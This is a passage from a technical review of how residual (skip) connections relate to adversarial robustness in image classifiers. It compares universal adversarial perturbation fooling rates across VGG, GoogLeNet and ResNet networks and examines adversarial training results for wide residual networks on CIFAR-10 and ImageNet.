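In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' own results, ResNet-152 looks more vulnerable than the VGGs. The first four columns of numbers are fooling rates with a max-norm limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, and the last column is fooling rates with a Euclidean limit of 2,000.

| Pattern made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Own network, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
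| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

When each network is attacked with the universal perturbation computed for it, ResNet-152 is the easiest of the four networks to fool under the max-norm limit, and VGG-16 is the easiest under the Euclidean limit. Universal perturbations transfer better from the VGG networks to ResNet-152 than in the other direction, and Su and colleagues later found the same asymmetry for perturbations of single images.

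Fooling rates are not a fair way to compare networks of different accuracy, because they count changed labels rather than errors. If a network has 78% accuracy and a fooling rate of 84%, its accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 0 to 38%. It reaches 38% if all the unchanged labels are correct and the perturbation corrects every image the network had misclassified. A less accurate network may also have more images close to a decision boundary, whose labels change easily.

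### Stronger attacks change the order

Later methods treat the search as an ordinary training problem. SPGD (stochastic projected gradient descent) looks for the pattern that solves

maximize the average of L(f(x + v), y), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

At each step, it updates v using the average gradient over a mini-batch of images. AT-UAP makes the task harder by first altering each image so that the network classifies it with more confidence, which the pattern then has to overcome.

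Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further with DM-UAP in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. For each mini-batch, they first adjust the network's weights slightly to lower its loss on the unaltered images, then adjust the images to lower the loss again, and finally change the perturbation to raise the loss. The next mini-batch starts from the original weights. The permitted adjustments grow during the attack, so the perturbation is trained to fool easy cases first and then harder ones.

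They list these fooling rates for patterns made and tested on the same network. Most of the rates come from the papers that introduced each attack. NAG trains a second network to generate patterns.

| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| NAG | 77.6% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 87.2% |
| AT-UAP | 97.5% | 97.6% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
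| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

The 2016 method and NAG fool ResNet-152 more often than either VGG network, while AT-UAP and DM-UAP fool it less often. The early ranking of the networks therefore partly reflected how well the attacks worked on each one. The newer attacks fool GoogLeNet, which has no skip connections, about as often as ResNet-152, so a network can have a lower fooling rate without skip connections.

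Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, kept the optimization procedure fixed and changed only the loss. They used 20,000 ImageNet images and again a limit of 10:

| What the attack tries to do | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the activations in hidden layers | 95.8% | 95.6% | 78.5% |
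| Make the logits less similar to the original ones | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Raise another logit above that of the original class | 88.8% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Raise the cross-entropy | 96.2% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| Move the image towards its least likely class | 89.6% | 89.4% | 84.8% |

ResNet-50 is harder to fool in every row. Weng and colleagues argue that the residual connection is the main reason for the large gap in the first row, but they did not test the network without it. In the second row, a different loss fools ResNet-50 on almost 95% of the images within the same limit. The network is therefore vulnerable to universal perturbations, and the loss based on activations is less effective at finding them.

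Weng and colleagues also trained generator networks that work on any image but produce a different perturbation for each, rather than a single fixed pattern. ResNet-50 was again harder to fool than VGG-16 with every loss, but the gap was now widest for the least likely class, where the rates were 91.6% for VGG-16 and 76.4% for ResNet-50.

The order is reversed on CIFAR-10. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) compares a VGG-19 and a ResNet-101 with similar accuracy on unaltered images, 93.3% and 94.0%. The perturbation's max-norm is limited to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 levels out of 255.

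| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 57.2% | 76.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool, which uses no images | 20.1% | 36.5% |
| UAN, a generator | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| GUAP, a generator | 84.3% | 88.6% |

All four attacks fool ResNet-101 more often, though the gap shrinks from 19 points with the 2016 method to 4 with GUAP. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equal in size, so a pattern that gives every image the same label changes about 90% of the labels. GUAP's fooling rate is close to this on both networks, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

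GUAP can also shift pixels by a small distance, using the same shifts for every image. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues combined these shifts with the added pattern, they fooled VGG-19 and ResNet-101 at nearly equal rates, 89.59% and 89.56%. On ImageNet, the added pattern alone fooled VGG-19 on 94.8% of the images and ResNet-152 on 95.2%.

### Attacks without training images

An attacker may not have any images like those the network was trained on. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, feed the pattern into the network by itself and make the activations in many layers as large as possible:

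maximize log(‖l₁(v)‖ · ‖l₂(v)‖ · … · ‖l_K(v)‖), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

Here lᵢ(v) is the output of layer i. For VGG, the method uses all the convolutional layers. For ResNet-152, it uses the last layer of each residual block and the convolutions outside the blocks. The idea is that a pattern activating many filters will also disturb the features of a real image.

The pattern on its own is much weaker than the images the network normally receives, so Mopuri and colleagues also tried adding it to random noise with the mean and range of real images, and then to real training images.

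| Network | Random pattern | Pattern alone | With noise | With real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |

ResNet-152 has the lowest fooling rate for each version of the attack, but this does not establish how robust it is, because other perturbations fooled it more often. With noise in place of real images, a pattern made on VGG-F, a small plain network, fooled ResNet-152 on 40.7% of the images, while the pattern made on ResNet-152 itself fooled it on only 37.3%. With real images, the attack's fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 66.7%, still far below the 92.9% that DM-UAP later reached at the same limit.

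Which architecture is more vulnerable also depends on the task. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two networks that estimate the distance to each point in a scene, one built on VGG and the other on ResNet-50. The noise version of the attack moved the estimate beyond a fixed tolerance for 22.7% of the pixels with the VGG network and 47.6% with the ResNet network.

### Transfer between ResNet-152 and VGG

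Patterns do not transfer equally well in both directions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report these fooling rates for SPGD with 10,000 images:

| Pattern made on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.3% | 54.2% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 36.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 50.5% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 44.7% |
| VGG-16 | 40.7% | 43.5% | 92.8% | 83.2% | 44.4% |
| VGG-19 | 40.8% | 47.8% | 84.3% | 92.9% | 45.4% |
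| ResNet-152 | 46.1% | 55.0% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 90.3% |

The pattern made on ResNet-152 fools the VGGs on 74% to 77% of the images, while the patterns made on the VGGs fool ResNet-152 on about 45%. Either ResNet-152 produces better patterns, or it is a harder target, or both. The results for the other two networks help separate these possibilities.

The ResNet-152 pattern fools AlexNet and GoogLeNet 5 to 12 points more often than the VGG patterns do, so it is somewhat better in general. Patterns made on AlexNet and GoogLeNet fool ResNet-152 21 to 25 points less often than they fool the VGGs. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from ResNet-152 being harder to fool in this experiment.

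Patterns made on transformers show the same difference. With DM-UAP, a pattern made on the vision transformer ViT-B fooled VGG-19 on 61.6% of the images and ResNet-152 on 38.3%. For patterns made on three other transformers, the difference was 22 to 24 points.

In the 2016 results, however, ResNet-152 was the easier target. The GoogLeNet pattern fooled it on 45.5% of the images, compared with about 39% for the VGGs. The attack method alone cannot explain this reversal, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues also reran the 2016 method:

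| Attack | VGG-19 pattern on ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 pattern on VGG-19 | ResNet-152 pattern on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, original results | 58.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |
| 2016 method, rerun in 2025 | 30.5% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| SPGD | 45.4% | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DM-UAP | 55.8% | 79.1% | 92.9% |

In the rerun, the asymmetry is reversed, and the rate for ResNet-152 on its own pattern is 27 points lower than in the original results. The two groups may have used different trained copies of the networks, image preparation or attack settings. Whatever the cause, its effect was larger than most of the differences between architectures.

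The number of training images also matters. With 500 images instead of 10,000, the SPGD pattern for ResNet-152 almost stops working on its own network:

| Attack with 500 images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 73.1% | 65.5% | 18.9% |
| AT-UAP | 90.1% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| DM-UAP | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83.9% |

AT-UAP and DM-UAP fool ResNet-152 on more than 80% of the images with the same amount of data and the same size limit as SPGD, so the SPGD figure alone overstates the network's robustness. An SPGD pattern made on AlexNet from 500 images fools ResNet-152 on 28.1% of the images, which is also more than the SPGD pattern made on ResNet-152 itself.

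The low figure therefore reflects a failure of the attack. The attack may have failed because a smaller sample also means fewer steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list 20 passes through the sample in batches of 125, or 1,600 steps for 10,000 images but only 80 for 500. Weng and colleagues achieved a high fooling rate on ResNet-50 with only 100 images, so residual networks in general do not require large samples.

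### Rival explanations

Newer attacks may fool ResNets less often than VGGs because of depth rather than skip connections. ResNet-152 has eight times as many layers as VGG-19. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also made a pattern on AlexNet and VGG-16 together. With DM-UAP and 10,000 images, it fooled ResNet-50 on 63.9% of images and ResNet-152 on 51.5%. Both networks have skip connections throughout, so the 12-point difference must have another cause, such as depth or accuracy.

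Higher accuracy could also make a network's labels harder to change, but accuracy alone cannot explain the order. ResNet-152 is about six points more accurate than VGG-19 on ImageNet. But GoogLeNet is less accurate than VGG-19 in Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' tests, and the AlexNet pattern in the SPGD experiment fooled GoogLeNet less often than it fooled VGG-19.

Batch normalization, which the original VGGs lack, may also matter. Benz and colleagues found that it makes networks more vulnerable to perturbations of single images. If the same is true for universal perturbations, it would help explain the 2016 results, but not why newer attacks fool ResNet-152 less often than the VGGs.

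A better test could start with He and colleagues' matched pair of 18-layer plain and residual networks. Researchers could train several copies of each and generate patterns with SPGD, AT-UAP and DM-UAP, using the same images and enough steps for the fooling rate to level off. They would then test every pattern on every copy and record the highest fooling rate that any pattern achieves on each. This would reduce the risk of mistaking a failed attack for robustness.

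A consistent gap between the plain and residual copies would suggest that the skip connections cause it. Repeating the test without batch normalization, using Fixup in the residual network, would show whether the gap depends on normalization. Adding ResNet-34 would show how much depth changes the result in networks with skip connections. Testing the plain and residual networks on patterns made on an unrelated network, such as AlexNet, would show whether one is harder to fool. Testing their own patterns on AlexNet would show whether one network's patterns transfer better.

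## Residual networks under adversarial training

With ordinary training, both plain and residual networks probably lose nearly all their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the usual limit for that dataset. Adversarial training can raise accuracy under such attacks to more than 70%. Among convolutional networks, researchers most often train very wide ResNets this way.

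Under adversarial training, skip connections could make it possible to train a deep network on this harder task, or they could make the trained network less sensitive to changes in the image. Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish these effects, because it also rises when a network classifies more clean images correctly, even if its sensitivity is unchanged.

### One training step

Adversarial training is a min-max problem: it looks for the weights with the lowest average loss under the worst allowed perturbation, which PGD approximates. In a typical set-up, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, use, the attacker takes ten PGD steps of 2 levels each. One training step then works as follows:

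1. Take a mini-batch of images, often with a small random change to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

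A pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there for the other six rounds. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value can still move back down. Each round needs a forward and a backward pass, so the whole training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Step 5 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. This is reasonable if PGD has found the maximum, because a tiny change to the weights then changes the maximum loss by essentially the same amount as the loss at that perturbation. PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. One run is usually about as good as many, although there could still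 be a much worse perturbation that gradient steps don't reach.

### Why the networks became wide

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A robust network has to separate neighbourhoods of images rather than single points, which can require a more complicated decision boundary. When they widened their CIFAR-10 ResNet tenfold, both clean and robust accuracy improved significantly. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) sums up their result as "capacity alone helps", even for networks trained only on ordinary images.

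Zagoruyko and Komodakis proposed the wide residual network (WRN) in 2016. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, so its three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels instead of 16, 32 and 64. Each stage contains five pre-activation blocks of two layers. Having ten times as many channels gives most layers about a hundred times as many weights, and the network has 46 million weights in total.

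Later work showed that width has a drawback. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into accuracy on unperturbed images and perturbation stability. Perturbation stability is the share of images for which no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and is stable on it. If a network classifies 85% of the images correctly and is stable on 60%, its robust accuracy can be anywhere from 45% to 60%.

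They write the training loss for one image as

L(x) + λ · (max L(x + d) − L(x))

With λ = 1 this is the loss of Mądry and colleagues. A larger λ gives more weight to keeping the network's output stable under attack. If an image has a loss of 0.5 without the attack and 1.5 with it, the total is 1.5 for λ = 1 and 6.5 for λ = 6. TRADES replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities.

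Wu, Chen and colleagues trained 34-layer WRNs of different widths with TRADES and λ = 6. As width increased, clean accuracy rose but stability fell steadily. A network at five times the normal width had slightly higher robust accuracy than one at ten times. They recommend a larger λ for wider networks, because a wide network trained with a value tuned on a small one gains clean accuracy but loses stability.

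All the networks in this experiment have skip connections, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of removing them. But stability is the right quantity for judging whether skip connections make a network less sensitive, because it leaves out how many images the network classifies correctly.

### Where to put the layers

Huang, Wang and colleagues found that adding weights does not reliably make a network more robust. They gave each of the three stages of WRN-34-10 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million. At around 20 million weights, changing only the arrangement of the blocks changed accuracy under PGD by about 6 points.

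The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and about half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well. With widths of 10, 10 and 4 instead of 10 throughout, the network reached 55.0% accuracy under PGD with 17 million weights. Removing the last stage made the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one, so some capacity there is necessary.

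Their theoretical explanation is that wider and deeper networks have a larger upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For random weights with standard deviation σ, each fully connected layer contributes a factor of

(√inputs + √outputs) · σ

The bound grows with width only if σ stays the same. With He initialization, σ is √(2/h) for a layer with h inputs and h outputs, so the factor is about 2.8 at any width. The bound also multiplies these factors across layers, as it does for a plain network. The measurements, which used PGD to estimate how far the output of trained networks can move, are more convincing. The output moved less when the last stage was smaller, but narrowing the first stage had no such effect on the whole network.

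Huang, Wang and colleagues applied the new arrangement to a VGG, a DenseNet, a network from an automated search and a WRN. It improved the best checkpoints' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. The choice of when to stop training made a larger difference. The ordinary WRN-34-12 had 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but only 46.1% at its last. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of overfitting mainly to falling stability.

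In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks to find the best balance of depth and width for a fixed amount of computation. To measure the balance, they added the number of blocks in all stages to the widening factors of all stages, then calculated the blocks' share of that total. Robust accuracy peaked at a share of about 0.7 and fell quickly beyond it.

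| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 16, 16, 16 | 0.41 |
| WRN-A1, their smallest design | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 0.70 |

WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16 with only a fourteenth of the weights. It again has a small last stage.

On ImageNet, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, also found that deep and narrow networks do better. They divide the width of each stage by its number of blocks and average the results over all stages but the last. For ResNet-50 this gives

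(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32

and the most robust networks had values between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and a ratio of 9. If the ratio is close to zero, adversarial training becomes unstable.

These results suggest that skip connections play an indirect role by making deep, narrow networks practical to train, regardless of how they affect the finished network's sensitivity. WRN-A1 has about 70 layers, while plain CIFAR-10 networks already get worse between 20 and 56 layers with ordinary training. A plain network of WRN-A1's shape would therefore probably be hard to train even without adversarial training.

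### Activation order and block design

Pre-activation matters more in adversarially trained networks than in ordinarily trained networks of similar depth. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared it with the original layer order in three kinds of residual block. It improved robust accuracy substantially in the basic two-layer block. In bottlenecks the order made little difference, though pre-activation had a slight advantage in large networks. The researchers offer no theoretical explanation, and their experiment does not show whether the gain comes from the exact identity path or from the changed position of batch normalization.

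The other architecture studies do not help decide this. Wu, Chen and colleagues changed the width, and Huang, Wang and colleagues changed both depth and width. Peng and colleagues tested the balance of depth and width, the first layers, the activation function and a component called squeeze-and-excitation, but not pre-activation or the skip connection. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, compared components under fixed parameter budgets because researchers had rarely kept network size constant.

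Huang, Lu and colleagues fixed the order at pre-activation, then improved the block step by step. The networks below all have 33 blocks and between 262 and 270 million weights. The attack is 40-step Carlini–Wagner with the 8-level limit.

| Block | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck | 85.5% | 55.1% |
| Bottleneck with parallel convolutions | 85.5% | 55.5% |
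| The same, with convolutions also feeding one another | 86.3% | 56.9% |
| The same, with squeeze-and-excitation and an extra skip connection | 86.6% | 57.8% |

The block as a whole adds about 3 points. With the block and the better balance of depth and width, a network with 147 million weights reached 56.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.8% for WRN-70-16, which has 267 million.

Peng and colleagues improved ResNet-50 in a similar way while keeping its size almost constant. They used a fast form of adversarial training on ImageNet and tested with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 4 levels:

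| Cumulative change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Deeper and narrower | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| Less abrupt shrinking of the image at the start | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| Smooth activation function instead of ReLU | 62.0% | 39.7% |

The standard network keeps 55% of its correct answers under attack, and the final network keeps 64%. Both have skip connections throughout, so a network can become considerably less sensitive to attack without any change to its skip connections.

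Whether some of these choices help depends on the training method. Peng and colleagues found that smooth activation functions helped consistently, but Huang, Lu and colleagues found that ReLU was usually better with standard adversarial training, and that smooth functions helped only with a longer, more complex training procedure.

### Adding and removing connections

The most direct test of skip connections is to remove them and repeat the adversarial training. Huang, Lu and colleagues did this with the basic block, in networks of several sizes. They published the results only as a curve on a graph, without a table of accuracies, and their conclusions compare only the residual blocks with one another. Even a clear gap in robust accuracy would not show whether the plain networks were more sensitive or had trained badly. Distinguishing these explanations would also require comparing the clean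 accuracy and stability of each residual network with those of its plain counterpart.

Huang, Lu and colleagues call it a "well-founded observation" that residual connections help robustness in general. Their support for this is weak, because they rely on Cazenavette and colleagues, whose one-step attack gave mixed results on the wider networks.

Their work on squeeze-and-excitation contains a cleaner experiment with a single added connection. This component averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small network, and uses the result to multiply each channel by a number s between 0 and 1. With a skip connection around it, the output for a channel z is

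z + s·z = (1 + s)·z

so the component can amplify a channel but no longer suppress it. The extra connection has no weights, and the two networks with it and without it both have 296 million:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No squeeze-and-excitation | 85.5% | 55.1% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 84.6% | 54.5% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation with a skip connection | 85.8% | 56.0% |

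The skip connection raises accuracy under attack by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. If the network had kept the same share of its correct answers under attack as before, the higher clean accuracy alone would have added about 0.8 points, so roughly half of the gain under attack comes from better classification. The experiment also concerns only one component inside a block that already has an ordinary skip connection, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing the main path.

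Ordinary squeeze-and-excitation may not always be harmful either. Peng and colleagues found that it improved robustness on ImageNet, and they suspected that the results disagree because the component's small network differed in size. They used a quarter as many hidden units as channels, while Huang, Lu and colleagues had used a sixteenth. But this explanation is incomplete, because in Peng and colleagues' own tests on WRNs, the component became harmful only when this ratio fell below one thirty-second.

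Automated searches have also favoured more connections. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) ranked 1,000 architectures by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training and compared the best 300 with the worst 300. Architectures with denser connections tended to be more robust. However, these connections can contain convolutions, so a denser architecture may also do more computation and have more capacity, which would make it more robust even if the additional paths themselves did not help.

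The advantage of dense connections also did not hold against a good WRN. Huang, Lu and colleagues used the same TRADES recipe to train WRN-28-10 and RobNet-large-v2, a network of similar size from this search. Under AutoAttack, RobNet reached 47.5% accuracy and the WRN 51.7%. Dense connections are therefore useful within one family of architectures, but they do not reliably predict which of two families is more robust.

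Adversarially trained plain networks do exist, and they are far from helpless. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained VGG-11 alongside two networks with skip connections. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit, and the last column gives the share of correct answers that survive AutoAttack:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
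| VGG-11 | 9.2 million | 77.8% | 39.8% | 51% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 86.1% | 50.3% | 58% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 87.2% | 49.2% | 56% |

VGG-11 trails the WRN by 9.3 points under attack. If it had the WRN's clean accuracy but still kept only 51% of its correct answers, its accuracy under attack would be 44.6%, closing about half of the gap. The other half comes from VGG-11's greater sensitivity to the attack. This split is rough, because the extra images the WRN classifies correctly are probably harder and easier to attack.

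The remaining difference favours the networks with skip connections, but VGG-11 is also much shallower than both. DenseNet-121 has fewer weights than VGG-11, so the number of weights cannot explain the whole gap. Depth can explain at least part of it, and skip connections make 121 layers trainable. The comparison is therefore better evidence that skip connections make demanding training feasible than that they make the learned function less sensitive to perturbations.

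### Extra data and the leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In August 2023, the leading network for CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit was a WRN-70-16 that Peng and colleagues had redesigned, with 71.07%. It no longer leads, but the way it reached this figure is informative, because they trained the standard and redesigned networks with three amounts of data:

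| Training images | Standard, clean | Standard, AutoAttack | Redesigned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 86.3% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| With 1 million generated images | 91.8% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| With 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 71.1% |

The generated images come from a diffusion model and need no additional photographs. They raised the standard network's robust accuracy by 20.5 points, while the redesign added between 0.4 and 1.9 points. The standard network kept 76% of its correct answers under attack, up from 58%, with the same skip connections in every run. The images themselves account for only part of this gain, since the recipes also differ and training on this many images takes far more computation. Peng and colleagues had the resources for the largest run only on CIFAR-10.

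Changing the architecture can still save a great deal of computation. With 1 million generated images, the standard WRN-28-10 reached 61.7%, and WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many weights, reached 65.0%. The redesigned WRN-28-10 reached 65.1%, so the redesign improved the result about as much as the sevenfold increase in size.

Extra real images help too. The smallest complete network by Huang, Lu and colleagues, with 19 million weights, reached 59.4% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 63.7% with 500,000 extra images. Their largest network reached 61.1% without extra data.

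On ImageNet, attackers usually get a limit of 4 levels. Peng and colleagues trained these networks from random weights with full adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Network | Standard design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8% | 46.3% |
| WRN-101-2 | 42.0% | 48.9% |

Here the redesign adds 6 to 9 points, much more than on CIFAR-10. The redesigned ResNet-50 is more robust than the standard WRN-101-2, which has almost five times as many weights.

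By 2025, researchers were also training vision transformers to compete with the top CIFAR-10 networks. Transformers also have skip connections, so their success is no evidence that a network can succeed without them. It also does not show that skip connections cause robustness, because a ranking of WRNs and transformers contains no plain network of similar depth trained with similar data and computation.
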